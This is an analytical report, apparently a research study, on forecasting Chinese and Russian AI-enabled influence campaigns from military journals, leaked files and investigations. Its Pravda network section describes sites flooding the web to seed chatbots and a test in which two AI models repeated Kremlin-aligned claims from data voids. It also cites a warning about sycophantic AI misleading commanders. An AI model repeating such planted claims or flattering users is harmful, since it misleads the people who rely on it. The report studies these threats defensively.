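*PLA Daily* published its warning about flattering AI, or "AI sycophancy", in June 2026. Liu, in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*, reports that the newspaper called this a "severe threat" and traced it to developers training models on human feedback. A flattering model could confirm a commander's prejudices, leave out alternatives and make miscalculation more likely. Earlier that year the newspaper had urged the PLA to adopt AI faster, as Liu described in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*. The two positions are compatible, since the PLA can want to adopt AI quickly and still want its officers to distrust AI's answers.

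The sycophancy article dealt with command, intelligence assessment and wargaming, not propaganda. But the flaw could also affect an influence campaign that used a model to assess public reaction, as Li's design would. Falsely positive assessments would encourage officers to continue a campaign that nobody read.

### Counting the same article twice

Republished articles inflate any count. Two PLA teams republished their 2023 articles in a second journal, and state media routinely copy *PLA Daily*. Wang and colleagues found one or two articles a month in *PLA Daily* on using AI to strengthen kill chains, many of which the news agency Xinhua or Guangming Net also carried. This shows only that editors passed the articles on, though Wang and colleagues took it as a sign that the ideas were reaching the wider public.

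In January 2025, *PLA Daily* published an article on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI on a par with human intelligence, which also appeared on the websites of Xinhua, Sina and *Guangming Daily*. A web search could therefore return four copies. Software that compares titles can easily remove copies with the same title, but it will miss an article that its authors have renamed. Comparing author lists and searching for a distinctive sentence catches more renamed copies.

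### Searching for the right words

The Taiwanese researchers whom Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Drun criticised in China Brief had written 认知领域作战 or 认知作战 instead of the PLA's term, 认知域作战. All three terms contain 认知 (cognition) and 作战 (operations). The PLA puts 域 (domain) between them, while one Taiwanese version uses the longer word 领域 and the other leaves the domain out. An exact search for either Taiwanese version will therefore miss every article that uses only the PLA's term. Taiwanese researchers also write in traditional characters, so their searches of a mainland database that stores simplified ones may return nothing unless its software converts between them.

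The terms alone do not prove that these researchers overlooked PLA sources, because an author may search with the PLA's word and then use one more familiar to Taiwanese readers. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Drun's better evidence is a chapter on the subject from Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research that cited no PLA sources and drew mostly on Western ones.

Even the PLA's own term does not appear in all of the relevant literature. Smith and Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2023), in *PLA Social Media Warfare and the Cognitive Domain*, describe another term that PLA researchers had begun to use.

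| Search term | Usual English rendering | Effect on the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 认知域作战 | Cognitive domain operations | Finds the PLA's own usage, including articles on brain science that have nothing to do with propaganda |
| 认知领域作战 or 认知作战 | Cognitive (domain) operations | Misses articles that use only the PLA's term |
| 社交媒体战 | Social media warfare | Finds work on online platforms that a search for cognitive terms can miss |
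| 舆论战 | Public opinion warfare | Finds writing in the older vocabulary of the Three Warfares |
| 大模型 | Large model | Finds language models, but also models that generate nothing |

Recorded Future handled the last problem by counting a "large model" as generative AI only when other information confirmed it. Searching for 认知 and 作战 separately and reading every article that contains both would find more articles, but it takes longer because 认知 is also an ordinary word for understanding.

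Analysts can roughly estimate how many articles they have missed by comparing two searches. Suppose one term finds 40 articles, another finds 30, and 12 appear in both lists. The analyst has found 58 articles, and if the searches are independent, the total is about 40 × 30 ÷ 12, or 100. Writers who prefer one term tend to avoid the other, which makes the overlap too small and the estimate too high. The calculation is still a useful warning against treating the results of one search as complete.

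### When "deterrence" includes coercion

Western theorists usually separate deterrence, which persuades an opponent not to act, from compellence, which forces an opponent to do something. The Chinese word 威慑 (*weishe*) covers both. Cheng (2011), in *Chinese Views on Deterrence*, cites two Chinese authors, Peng and Yao, who say *weishe* can dissuade opponents from an action or persuade them of what they ought to do, and that in both cases the opponent must submit. The Heritage Foundation's *Evolving Chinese Thinking About Deterrence* notes that the official Chinese translation is "deterrence", which is misleading. Rice (2025), in *Understanding Weishe*, prefers to call the whole Chinese system "strategic coercion".

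The choice of translation affects how a foreign reader judges an article about influence. For example, a PLA author might write that social media campaigns should support *weishe* against Taiwan. Translating the word as "deterrence" suggests the campaigns are meant to discourage a declaration of independence, while "coercion" suggests they are meant to push Taiwan towards unification, which a reader would take as a much stronger signal of continuing interference.

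Always translating *weishe* as "coercion" would also mislead. *战略学(2020版)第八章 战赂威慑* (2020), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, presents the chapter on *weishe* from the 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* in Chinese and English. One passage describes making opponents see that an action would bring losses they could not bear or that outweighed their gains. That is close to the Western idea of deterrence, and "coercion" would exaggerate it.

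A small slip in the bilingual text can also change a sentence's meaning. In the Chinese, the greater the costs opponents foresee, the more strongly those costs affect their psychology, cognition and decisions. The English refers to "its psychological, cognitive, and decisionmaking power", which could be taken to mean that the opponent becomes more powerful. The Chinese heading misprints 战略 ("strategic") as 战赂, so an exact search for 战略威慑 ("strategic deterrence") would find the body of the chapter but miss its title.

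### Two English versions of an article on AGI

The January 2025 article on AGI is by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defense University. Hu, who held the rank of major general, was chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. The Chinese term 通用人工智能 can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. Rong and Hu write it once and then use the English letters "AGI", so they clearly mean the stronger idea. In Chinese policy documents the meaning is often unclear. In October 2025 the researcher Matthew Johnson argued in a piece for the Jamestown Foundation that AGI had become central to Beijing's strategy. The translator of Rong and Hu's article objected that Johnson had relied heavily on the ambiguous phrase and that much of his evidence fitted "general-purpose AI" better. The translation affects whether China appears to be racing to match the human mind or promoting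 useful software across its economy.

English readers can use that full translation, published in 2026, or a summary by Morris and Gao (2025) in the first issue of *PLA Watch*, a monthly newsletter.

| Passage | Full translation | Morris and Gao's summary |
|---|---|---|
| What decides the outcome of deterrence (人性) | "Human nature" | "Human judgment" |
| Risk of error | Lack of experience with AGI makes it easy to overestimate an adversary | Weapons under AGI's control might miscalculate threats |
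| AGI and persuasion | AGI could use language and deepfakes to change what people believe and shape opinion before a war | Not covered |

"Human judgment" makes Rong and Hu sound as if they were setting a rule about who may decide to fire. "Human nature" is vaguer, and they explain that they mean something formed by culture, history, behaviour and values. The second difference changes who makes the mistake. In the full translation, people misjudge an unfamiliar technology. Elsewhere, Rong and Hu write that AGI would reduce miscalculation but bring new uncertainties.

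The third difference matters most for forecasting influence operations. Morris and Gao were writing about deterrence and had no reason to cover the article's passages on persuasion, but a reader relying on their summary would not know the passages exist. The passages are still weak evidence of intent, because Rong and Hu present such persuasion as a danger from people with malicious aims. The article also seems to have had no follow-up. PLA writing in 2025 and 2026 turned to practical matters such as deploying models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

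Rong and Hu mistakenly credit Cornell University with a wargaming study in which language models launched nuclear attacks. The researchers came from Stanford, Georgia Tech, Northeastern and a programme at the Hoover Institution, and had posted the paper on a preprint server hosted at Cornell. The translator keeps the mistake but corrects it in a note, while Morris and Gao repeat it. Press reports often made the same mistake, so Rong and Hu may have learned of the study from the news instead of reading it.

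### Machine translation

AI models now do some of this translation. The translator of Rong and Hu used one and edited the result, and Goldstein used one to find out what the GoLaxy files were. Neither was a test of accuracy, and none of the collections described above includes a measure of how well machines translate PLA prose.

CSIS's bilingual texts would make such a test possible. A model could translate the Chinese, and specialists could compare its version with the published English without knowing which was which. They would need to score errors that change the meaning, such as confusing deterrence with coercion, separately from clumsy style. The test would also need recent texts, because a model may have seen older translations in training. Specialists could not simply use the published English as the answer key when it contains mistakes.

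Readers who don't know Chinese can still look for signs of a misleading translation. Bell's *‘Translators and traitors’*, a study of translated Chinese diplomatic statements, advises caution when a vivid image seems out of place, since the translator may have rendered an idiom literally. Unusual precision is another sign, because translators sometimes remove vagueness that the speaker intended. Bell's examples are not military, but the advice also applies to military writing. Takagi, for instance, reports a claim that a large enough model may develop "some magical functionality", a phrase worth checking against the Chinese before treating it as evidence of naive faith in AI. Bell also found that official translations vary in quality and sometimes address a different audience from the original.

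### Texts that foreigners can no longer read

In spring 2023, as the number of articles on ChatGPT was growing, CNKI, the largest Chinese academic database, suspended many foreign universities' access to its dissertations and conference papers. Losing the dissertations is a serious problem for anyone who studies PLA engineers, because students often describe in detail what they built and tested.

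Many of the journals that Wang and colleagues used do not offer full text online, so for some articles they had only an abstract or summary. Abstracts tend to focus on what a system achieves, while doubts and failures usually come later in the text. A sample with many abstracts will therefore probably make PLA researchers look more confident than they are. It will also lack most funding acknowledgements, which Wang and colleagues hoped to add in future and which are among the few signs of financial backing in an article.

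Morris and Gao expect the rules on military information that took effect on 1 March 2025 to restrict a different kind of source, mainly the images, maps and reports of troop movements that bloggers and other internet users share. Such material had become more valuable as official sources became scarcer. In December 2024, for example, amateur footage was some of the only evidence of a test flight by what appeared to be a new stealth fighter. Without such material, analysts must rely more on what PLA authors choose to publish and have fewer ways to check it.

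Losses of this kind bias a sample, because censors do not remove texts at random. In an invented example, 100 articles discuss AI and propaganda, of which 30 describe a tested system and 70 are general essays. If the authorities withdraw two-thirds of the first group and none of the second, a foreign reader will find 10 test reports among 80 articles. The share of test reports will have fallen from 30 to 12.5 per cent, and the PLA will seem to be doing more theorising and less building than it is. Anyone comparing a 2022 sample with a 2026 one should expect a distortion in this direction. Openly published issues can disappear too. The PDF of the *PLA Daily* issue that carried the AGI article has gone offline, although the text survives on other sites, so analysts who want others to be able to check a count have to save the articles when they make it.

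Recorded Future warns that Chinese counterintelligence might use generative AI to produce convincing material that misleads Western analysts, and researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences fear that rivals will plant fake technical documents for them to find. Forging one article would be easy, but forging a career would be much harder because it would need years of earlier papers, real co-authors and citations from other people. A new name with no publication history therefore deserves more suspicion than a researcher like Li.

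## Russian military journals and Russia's AI campaigns

Analysts have collected hundreds of Chinese articles on military AI, while English-language readers know the Russian debate mostly through a few reviews, translations and surveys. Russia's campaigns, however, are better documented than China's. American prosecutors have described the inner workings of one operation, and hackers and journalists have obtained internal files from others, so analysts can often identify who ran a campaign and who paid for it.

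### AI in *Voennaya Mysl*

*Voennaya Mysl* (*Military Thought*) is the flagship journal of Russia's General Staff. In April 2021 it published an overview of AI in future conflict by V. M. Burenok, a reserve major general who was president of the Russian Academy of Rocket and Artillery Sciences. He had also run a Defence Ministry institute that studies which weapons Russia should develop and buy. Fink (2021) reviewed the article for the NATO Defense College in *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare* and thought it important for Western observers.

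Burenok listed nine military uses of AI, including logistics, robots, reconnaissance and cyberattacks. Another was information warfare, in which he included online propaganda and counter-propaganda, "information diversions" and "artificial bots". "Diversions" is probably too mild a translation, because the Russian word *diversiya* normally means sabotage.

Burenok's article covers AI in both propaganda and the supply of spare parts, and it gives influence little weight. He listed the priorities of armed forces around the world as intelligence processing, groups of robots and the allocation of targets. He returned to propaganda only to describe American work, which in his account included gathering information to discredit foreign governments and party leaders. Among the unsolved problems he listed was getting machines to converse in natural language, so that specialists could talk to a military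 system under stress. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later and largely solved that problem. The same ability makes AI personas easier to produce, but Fink's summary of the article does not mention that use.

In June 2022, four months into the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the journal printed a broader article on future conflicts by Lieutenant General Serzhantov, another general and a reserve colonel. An English version appeared in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (2022), a newsletter from the American research organisation CNA. The three officers expected AI mainly to improve command decisions. They wrote at greater length about influence, and described a "behavioral" weapon that would use huge stores of data on people's habits to steer their actions. They called it "the weapon of tomorrow" and thought the United States was building it and collecting the data at a National Security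 Agency data centre in Utah.

The article is a poor guide even to Russia's main military effort, the war in Ukraine. It reports a consensus among military experts that large-scale wars were unlikely before 2030, and does not mention Ukraine. It may have been written before the invasion, or its authors may not have been free to discuss it.

Serzhantov and co-authors also borrowed their eight "basic principles" of future conflict, which include "limited goals" and "unlimited measures", from *Unrestricted Warfare*, a 1999 book by two Chinese colonels that lists the same eight in the same order. CNA's translation shows no acknowledgement of the book, so an analyst could mistake these Chinese ideas for evidence of Russian planning. The translation describes a "lightning-fast, anemic" paralysis of the enemy's command, where "anemic" probably mistranslates *beskrovnyi*, which usually means "bloodless".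 It also spells the lead author's name "Sergeantov", so an English search for "Serzhantov" would miss it.

Puranen and Kukkola reviewed Russian journals from January 2014 to October 2024 and identified seven core assumptions about AI. Most concern command, robots, deterrence and Russia's technological independence. They touch on influence mainly through the belief that a state which gains information superiority, in peacetime or at the start of a war, will win. Russian authors fit AI into their existing theories of information warfare, whereas Chinese authors expect it to revolutionise cognitive warfare. Chatham House (2021), a British think tank, had similarly found that Russian strategists saw AI as adding to existing strengths, including information operations. A reader used to PLA journals might therefore find no Russian counterpart to Li Bicheng and wrongly conclude that nobody in Russia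 was interested in using AI for influence.

### Mental war and reflexive control

Andrei Ilnitsky, then an adviser to Russia's defence minister, promoted the term "mental war" in 2021. Bazavluk and Kovalev (2025), in *Information Warfare in a Multipolar World*, write that mental war targets a nation's self-awareness, its mentality and the foundations of its civilisation. On their reading of Ilnitsky, a mental intrusion has taken place if the characteristic traits of one nation appear in another. Because this test infers an attack from its result, almost any foreign fashion could count as aggression, and the concept does not predict any particular method.

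Bazavluk and Kovalev add a list of AI methods, including deepfakes, sentiment analysis, "poisoned data" and "fake people". Their article is weak evidence of independent Russian thinking on AI, since they draw part of their account of AI propaganda from the 2023 study by Goldstein, Sastry and others, the American forecast that also served as the baseline for China. They work at civilian institutions, present the United States as the main aggressor, and propose Russia's move from defence to offence as a subject for future research, although Russian operators had already been attacking for years.

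The Soviet mathematical psychologist Vladimir Lefebvre developed reflexive control in the 1960s as a way of leading an opponent to reason his way to the decision you want. A commander who wants the enemy to send reserves north, for example, first works out what the enemy would take as proof of a northern attack, such as radio traffic and bridging equipment, and then supplies that proof. The enemy trusts the false conclusion because he draws it himself. The method requires a particular decision to aim at and a good model of how the opponent thinks, whereas ordinary propaganda only needs to make people believe or feel something.

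Serzhantov and his co-authors came close to this idea when they wrote of massive psychological pressure that would push leaders, soldiers and civilians to "consciously or spontaneously commit certain actions", but they did not connect it with AI. Reflexive control has two weaknesses for forecasting. The concept is some 60 years old, so it cannot be used to predict when Russia will adopt a new tool, and almost any successful deception fits it afterwards.

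### The forecast of 2020

In *Towards the 'Third Revolution in Military Affairs'* (2020), Rod Thornton and Marina Miron of King's College London made the best-known forecast from this literature. They argued that Western armed forces valued AI mainly as a tactical aid, while the Russian military saw its greatest use in strategic information warfare. They expected "game-changing" effects on enemy states.

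Thornton and Miron explained their reasoning in a shorter piece that July, *The advent of the ‘third revolution in military affairs’*. They quoted Gerasimov's statement that studying how to prepare and conduct "information actions" was the most important task of military science, and concluded that for his forces information "clearly trumps the use of force". But Gerasimov was telling scholars what to study, not telling the armed forces how to fight. They also quoted two analysts attached to the Russian military who thought AI offered "limitless cyber opportunities". They reported that Russians regularly described "hot wars" between major states as a thing of the past, but 19 months later Russia began the largest war in Europe since 1945.

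The forecast covers hacking as well as propaganda. Thornton and Miron worried most about a devastating AI-enabled cyberattack that would make a government lose control of its own society, though they acknowledged that this was still theoretical.

### The RT bot farm

In July 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had seized two internet domains and searched 968 bot accounts on X. The accounts belonged to invented people, many of them supposedly American. According to the department, a deputy editor-in-chief of the state broadcaster RT had led the development of the software behind them, because RT's managers wanted to distribute material by means other than television news. The developers began buying infrastructure in April 2022, the month after the European Union banned RT's broadcasts. In early 2023 an officer of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, set up a private intelligence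 organisation with money and approval from Vladimir Putin's Presidential Administration. RT employees joined it, and its members had access to the bots.

The FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024), a joint advisory with Dutch and Canadian agencies, describes how Meliorator worked. An operator chose a type of person for each "soul", or false identity, and the program filled in a location, political views and a life story. Under "thoughts", the operator selected automatic actions such as liking, commenting and reposting. The program also gave each account an internet address in its supposed country and automatically collected X's verification codes. Operators used it to target at least seven countries, including the United States, Germany and Ukraine. As of June 2024 it worked only on X, though its code contained references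 to Facebook and Instagram.

AI played a small part in this. The FBI describes the profile photographs as AI-made, but the photographs and biographical details came from Faker, a tool programmers commonly use to fill test databases with dummy entries. Most of the posts the Justice Department describes were videos of Putin shared by a supposed American. Neither agency published figures on how many people saw the posts.

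The software is closer to Li Bicheng's 2020 design than any Chinese network that investigators have found, because the type of person determined the topic and framing of the messages. RT's developers faced the same problem as Li and reached a similar solution, though nothing suggests that they had read his work.

### The Social Design Agency

Ilya Gambashidze, a sociologist, founded the Social Design Agency in Moscow in 2017. *Leaked Kremlin Files Reveal Russian Plot to Spread Chaos*, by the Israeli news outlet Shomrim, describes the agency's experience as political campaigns and public relations. Since 2022 the agency has run Doppelgänger, a campaign that copies the websites of real news organisations and fills them with false articles. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (2025) lists the campaign's aims as weakening support for Ukraine, promoting pro-Russian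 narratives and spreading distrust in Western democracies. CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) documents its advertising on Meta's platforms, and DomainTools' *The SDA / Structura / Doppelgänger, Influence Operations, Infrastructure, Reach, and Potential* (2026) describes how Telegram channels and bots on X spread the articles.

*Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (Lyndell, 2026) uses hacked correspondence to identify the staff. The Presidential Administration oversees hundreds of people, including Foreign Ministry employees and graduates of the ministry's university, who write false stories in several languages. Political strategists use AI to find each country's most sensitive issues, and designers make deepfakes. Recorded Future (2024) had already found AI-made voice-overs in the agency's videos, which were part of an operation dating back to at least December 2023.

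Linna (2025), a researcher at the European defence organisation Finabel, reports that the agency produced about 40,000 pieces of content and 33.9 million comments in the first four months of 2024, or roughly 280,000 comments a day. These figures come from the agency's own records, and a contractor has a strong incentive to report high numbers. Lyndell concluded that the team had so far failed more often than it had succeeded. The agency also still employs people for work that language models can do at low cost, since the 49 employees whom Britain sanctioned in May 2026 included writers and translators.

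Another set of files became public that month. Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky (2026), in *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West*, describe a May 2023 plan to deepen divisions among Western elites and encourage protests through "cognitive strikes" while "abandoning overtly pro-Russian messages". The files also cover offline operations. In September 2025, men from Serbia left severed pigs' heads marked "Macron" outside nine mosques and cultural centres in and around Paris. Another plan, apparently never carried out, was to desecrate a monument to Charles de Gaulle. The planners required that the perpetrators, who would probably be arrested, sincerely believe they were working for a Ukrainian charity. Their honest testimony would then have misled French investigators. This plan, which did not require AI, is very close to reflexive control.

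AI has a larger place in the agency's plans for 2026. An English translation, *Projects 2026* on Khodorkovsky's blog, which belongs to an exiled opponent of Putin, lists monthly targets for eight projects:

- For France, "AI News" would publish 540 videos a month. This figure counts 90 clips once for each of six platforms, so the real output would be three clips a day.
- For Germany, a copy of Wikipedia already held more than 200,000 pages. Staff would edit 100 of them a month, or about 0.6 per cent in a year.
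- The edited pages would also serve to "train" six AI platforms. The file does not explain how an outside company would do this, and sets a target of 500 a month without saying 500 of what.

In the German project, the agency alters a few articles among thousands of accurate ones on harmless subjects, so readers have little reason to suspect the altered ones, and software that collects text from the web is unlikely to single them out. Baker and Bengani (2026), in *Russia's Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality, Documents Show*, report a similar project for Armenia, with a proposal dated 14 April 2026, less than eight weeks before the country's election. They found three such sites, which a hosting company had recently suspended. Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan, the main target, won the election decisively.

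### CopyCop and Storm-1516

CopyCop is Recorded Future's name for a network of fake news sites that used language models to rewrite articles from real outlets. John Mark Dougan, a former US Marine who lives in Russia, ran it. Storm-1516 is Microsoft's name for a Russian group that invents scandals, publishes them on obscure sites and has other accounts spread them. Dougan's sites were among the group's main outlets until late 2024.

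Its best-known success was a false story that yachts had been bought for Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The story appeared on Dougan's DC Weekly in late 2023, and within weeks the US senators JD Vance and Thom Tillis and the congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene had repeated versions of it. None of the Chinese campaigns that OpenAI traced had comparable reach. AI helped the site look like a working newspaper, but there is no evidence that AI invented the story. Its spread depended more on politicians wanting to use it than on how fluently it was written.

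The Social Design Agency kept these reposts and the efforts to debunk the story in a folder about "the work of the Doppelgänger group" intended for the Presidential Administration. Either the two operations overlapped or one contractor claimed credit for another's work. A researcher relying on such a folder could easily attribute a campaign to the wrong organisation.

Military intelligence had a more direct role here than in the other campaigns. *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*, by gnidaproject, a group that tracks Russian disinformation, cites the US Treasury's finding that a unit of the GRU, the General Staff's intelligence service, financed an AI server and a network of about 100 websites. The money went through the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank that Dougan had joined in 2021. gnidaproject also concludes from the leaked chats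 that Sofia Zakharova, an official in the Presidential Administration, at least coordinated Storm-1516's work. In *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“* ("Your fight is on the information front"), Bernhard (2026) reported in November on a hack of Dougan's own systems that exposed his financiers and the extent of his work for Russia.

Storm-1516 now usually creates a disposable site for each story, but it built 100 fake media sites for Germany's 2025 election and at least 175 for Moldova's. Internal reports claim more than 86 million views for a false story about a Dubai apartment for Zelensky's mother, and over ten million for one about a villa Pashinyan had supposedly bought. These totals are hard to interpret. The reports credit 17 to 19 "counterparties" with spreading the stories and generating millions of views by themselves. They also track the reach of debunkings, so some of the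 people counted may have been reading that the story was false.

### Sites written for chatbots

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish Russian state media and Telegram posts in many languages. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed it in 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, a web company in occupied Crimea. The sites publish millions of articles a year but attract few human visitors, which leads many researchers to suspect that the articles are aimed at search engines and AI models.

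A chatbot can pick up such material even if no one has tampered with its training. If a user asks about a subject that reputable outlets have not covered, the chatbot searches the web, finds only the sites that do cover it, and summarises them. The Global Disinformation Index tested this in October with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and the French model Mistral Large. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) found that both repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70 per cent of 128 answers.

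An ordinary user would not meet that rate, because GDI tested subjects where it knew that other coverage was scarce. The test also covered Kremlin-aligned sites in general, so it does not measure the Pravda network's own contribution. GDI, which compiles lists of excluded sites for advertisers, suggests such a list as a remedy. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) had also reported chatbots citing a banned Russian source in July.

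| Campaign | Operator | Use of AI | Scale | Evidence of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT bot farm | RT staff and an FSB officer | Invented profiles | 968 accounts on X | None published |
| Social Design Agency | Contractor under the Presidential Administration | Voice-overs, deepfakes, choice of issues | 33.9 million comments in four months, by its own count | Mostly self-reported, with more failures than successes |
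| CopyCop and Storm-1516 | Dougan and others, with GRU money | Rewritten news articles | 100 sites for Germany, at least 175 for Moldova | Members of Congress repeated one story. Internal reports claim up to 86 million views |
| Pravda network | A web company in Crimea | Chatbots are a likely target | Millions of articles a year | Few human readers. Chatbots repeat Kremlin-aligned claims on neglected subjects |

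### Aims, tools, operators and timing

The journals were most accurate about Russia's aims. Serzhantov and his co-authors described the United States as exploiting dissatisfaction with a government, inflaming social divisions and mobilising protest, and the 2023 plan for "cognitive strikes" proposes doing much the same to the West. However, a forecaster who read no Russian could have listed these aims, because Gerasimov had made similar remarks in 2013 and Russia had pursued the same aims when it interfered in the 2016 US election.

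The journals were much less useful for forecasting tools. Burenok's "artificial bots" did appear, but the phrase is too short to distinguish the RT software from Russia's much older bots. None of the military authors described newspapers filled by language models, altered copies of Wikipedia or articles meant for chatbots. The nearest match is the "poisoned data" in Bazavluk and Kovalev's list, but they published in 2025, after researchers had exposed the Pravda network.

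Thornton and Miron's forecast was more specific, and the table rewords it as claims that someone can check.

| Claim | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Russia will use AI in information campaigns against foreign societies | Correct |
| The armed forces will lead these campaigns | Partly. The GRU financed an AI server and websites, but the Presidential Administration, RT and contractors ran much of the rest |
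| AI will matter more to Russia here than in weapons and command | Probably wrong. Puranen and Kukkola found that many Russian scholars regard the war in Ukraine as a showcase for AI in drones, air defence and command |
| The effects will be strategic, up to the collapse of a state | Nothing close to this so far |

The journals were least useful for predicting who would run the campaigns. The people who ran them included a broadcaster's deputy editor, a sociologist who had managed election campaigns and a former US Marine, none of whom is known to have written for *Voennaya Mysl*. Chinese operations also relied heavily on companies. Russia's use of companies was already public because American prosecutors had charged the Internet Research Agency, a troll farm financed by the caterer Yevgeny Prigozhin, in 2018. Someone who knew only that case would have predicted that contractors close to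 the Kremlin would run the campaigns.

The GRU's role is the best evidence for using the journals to forecast Russia's AI campaigns, because the GRU and *Voennaya Mysl* both belong to the General Staff. But the officer who guided Dougan, according to the *Washington Post*, came from Unit 29155, which is known for sabotage rather than for studying propaganda or AI.

RT's developers were buying infrastructure two months before Serzhantov and his co-authors called influence through data a weapon of tomorrow. The invasion, the ban on RT and the arrival of cheap language models best explain the timing, and no journal announced any of them. Leaked plans are a better guide to dates, as the Armenian proposal shows. In September, Siskind (2026), in *Russia's AI Blueprint Exposes an Authoritarian Playbook*, used such documents to warn that the United States was on course to be the next target, in the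 November midterm elections. That forecast has a date but no threshold for what would count as an attack.

### Did the journals shape the climate?

Defenders of the method can reply that contractors do not need to read military journals for the method to work. On this view, officers spent years telling Russia's leaders that the West was waging war on Russian minds, and the leaders then hired people who could fight back. Lilly and Cheravitch (2020) offer some support, finding that official doctrine presents Russia as defensive and cooperative in the information sphere, while military literature and officials' statements favour offensive operations. The contractors' language also fits this view. They speak of "cognitive strikes", and Lyndell reports that the Doppelgänger team call themselves "ideological troops".

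The vocabulary could easily have come from elsewhere. Russian authors usually attribute the term "cognitive" warfare to NATO, and people in public relations like to describe their work in military terms. The aliases in the leaked chats include Edward Bernays, an American pioneer of public relations, but no reported alias is the name of a Soviet or Russian military theorist. The aliases are weak evidence, but they fit the agency's background in campaigning.

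The timing also partly weakens the argument. Russian officers wrote about information superiority for many years before 2022, so their articles cannot explain why Doppelgänger began that year. The articles may have made the Presidential Administration more willing to pay for the campaign. But Putin's officials had other reasons to believe in Western subversion, including the protests of 2011 and 2012, and they had supported covert propaganda long before anyone wrote about AI in *Voennaya Mysl*. If the same fears led to both the articles and the contracts, the articles could still help a forecaster, but only as further evidence of an attitude that Russia's leaders express openly.

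Journalists have leaked internal plans, chats and reports from at least two breaches of the Social Design Agency. They could test the claim by searching these files for "mental war", the names of military authors or passages copied from their articles. Published accounts of the files mention no such borrowing, but the reporters were investigating the operations and who paid for them, and had little reason to check for it.

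## American and NATO writing as a foreign analyst would read it

Chinese and Russian analysts read Western military journals for the same reason that Western analysts read theirs. Suppose an analyst in Beijing has to predict how the United States and its allies will use AI to sway foreign publics. She has far more to read than her American counterparts do, almost all of it free and in English. Journalists and researchers have since exposed several covert American campaigns, so we can check how well her reading would have prepared her.

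### What doctrine leaves out

The analyst would probably start with doctrine, because the Americans and NATO publish much of theirs. Since 2010 American forces have called their psychological operations "military information support operations". Joint doctrine, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff adopt for all the services, defines these as planned operations that convey selected information to foreign audiences to influence their emotions, motives, reasoning and behaviour. The definition fits a leaflet, a radio programme or a network of fake accounts equally well, so she would learn from it only that American forces try to influence foreigners, which she already knew.

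NATO's doctrine is no more revealing. According to Small Wars Journal's *Sovereign Shield, Alliance Sword* (2026), officers often read the main allied publications on strategic communications as defensive and reactive, since the alliance does not start wars. NATO has also approved a Cognitive Warfare Concept, whose ideas may later become doctrine. Allied Command Transformation, which prepares NATO for future wars, describes it as a shared framework for understanding how adversaries manipulate public opinion.

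For anything about AI personas, the analyst would have to turn to less authoritative texts, as Western analysts of the PLA do. These are essays, either commissioned or volunteered by an officer, and requests from offices that want to buy a tool.

### NATO's papers on cognitive warfare

In an early essay for the Innovation Hub, a forum sponsored by NATO's Allied Command Transformation, François du Cluzel (2020) urged NATO to add a "human domain" to its five operational domains of land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. He expected AI tools to give propagandists much greater power over people's behaviour, and he wanted NATO to do more than defend itself, writing that "developing capabilities to harm the cognitive abilities of opponents will be a necessity". According to a notice at the front, the paper reflects discussions on the hub's forums and may not be quoted as an official statement.

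A reader used to the Party's newspapers might have taken that notice for a formality, since a NATO command had sponsored the study, and predicted that NATO would soon declare a sixth domain. Five years later it had not. NATO's *Cognitive Warfare*, a 2025 report from the office of its chief scientist, Steen Søndergaard, lists the same five domains and acknowledges that cognition is not one of them.

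The chief scientist's report is easy to misread. Its contributors describe NATO's research on the subject as purely defensive, but in the foreword Søndergaard calls for investment in the ability "to defend against and conduct Cognitive Warfare" and wants NATO to become better at predicting and manipulating what adversaries do. A foreign analyst would be right to notice the contradiction, though it may only mean that different people drafted the foreword and the body.

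A foreign analyst could make a worse mistake about secrecy. Since 2019, NATO has set up 20 research activities on cognitive warfare, with more than 200 experts from 26 countries. A box in the report describes 14 of them as classified, but the caption to a diagram of the same activities says "NATO UNCLASSIFIED or above". NATO uses the label NATO UNCLASSIFIED for material that is not secret but is not released to the public. An analyst who read only the box would report 14 secret projects to her superiors, when the true number could be much lower.

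*The Strategic Necessity of NATO's Cognitive Warfare Concept* (Krewson, 2025) is easy to quote out of context because Tanna Krewson writes several passages as an attacker to show how one works. She designed the concept, and she published the article in *The Three Swords*, the magazine of a NATO training centre, with a notice that the views are her own. She writes, "I can create fake AI-generated videos, fictitious speeches, and fabricated events," and then imagines timing messages by the heart rate on a victim's smartwatch. Anyone who quoted these lines without the surrounding paragraphs could present them as a confession by NATO's leading expert. Commentators similarly misread Gerasimov's account of modern conflict as a plan.

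A foreign analyst could find evidence of offensive intent in other Western writing without misquoting it. The Information Professionals Association's *Offensive Cognitive Warfare* (2025), a white paper from an American professional body, calls its subject "an essential warfighting opportunity" and opens with the US defence secretary's remarks on the need to demoralise enemies. Giordano (2026), in *Cognitive Warfare 2026*, an article for the US National Defense University, treated the chief scientist's report as a call for operational readiness. The Australian Army Research Centre published a fictional scenario of a future crisis in which a chatbot called "DC" sends messages favouring an American-led coalition to governments, news outlets and social media sites. The scenario is more specific than anything in the doctrine about how an allied force might use AI.

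### Telley's warning and his budget figures

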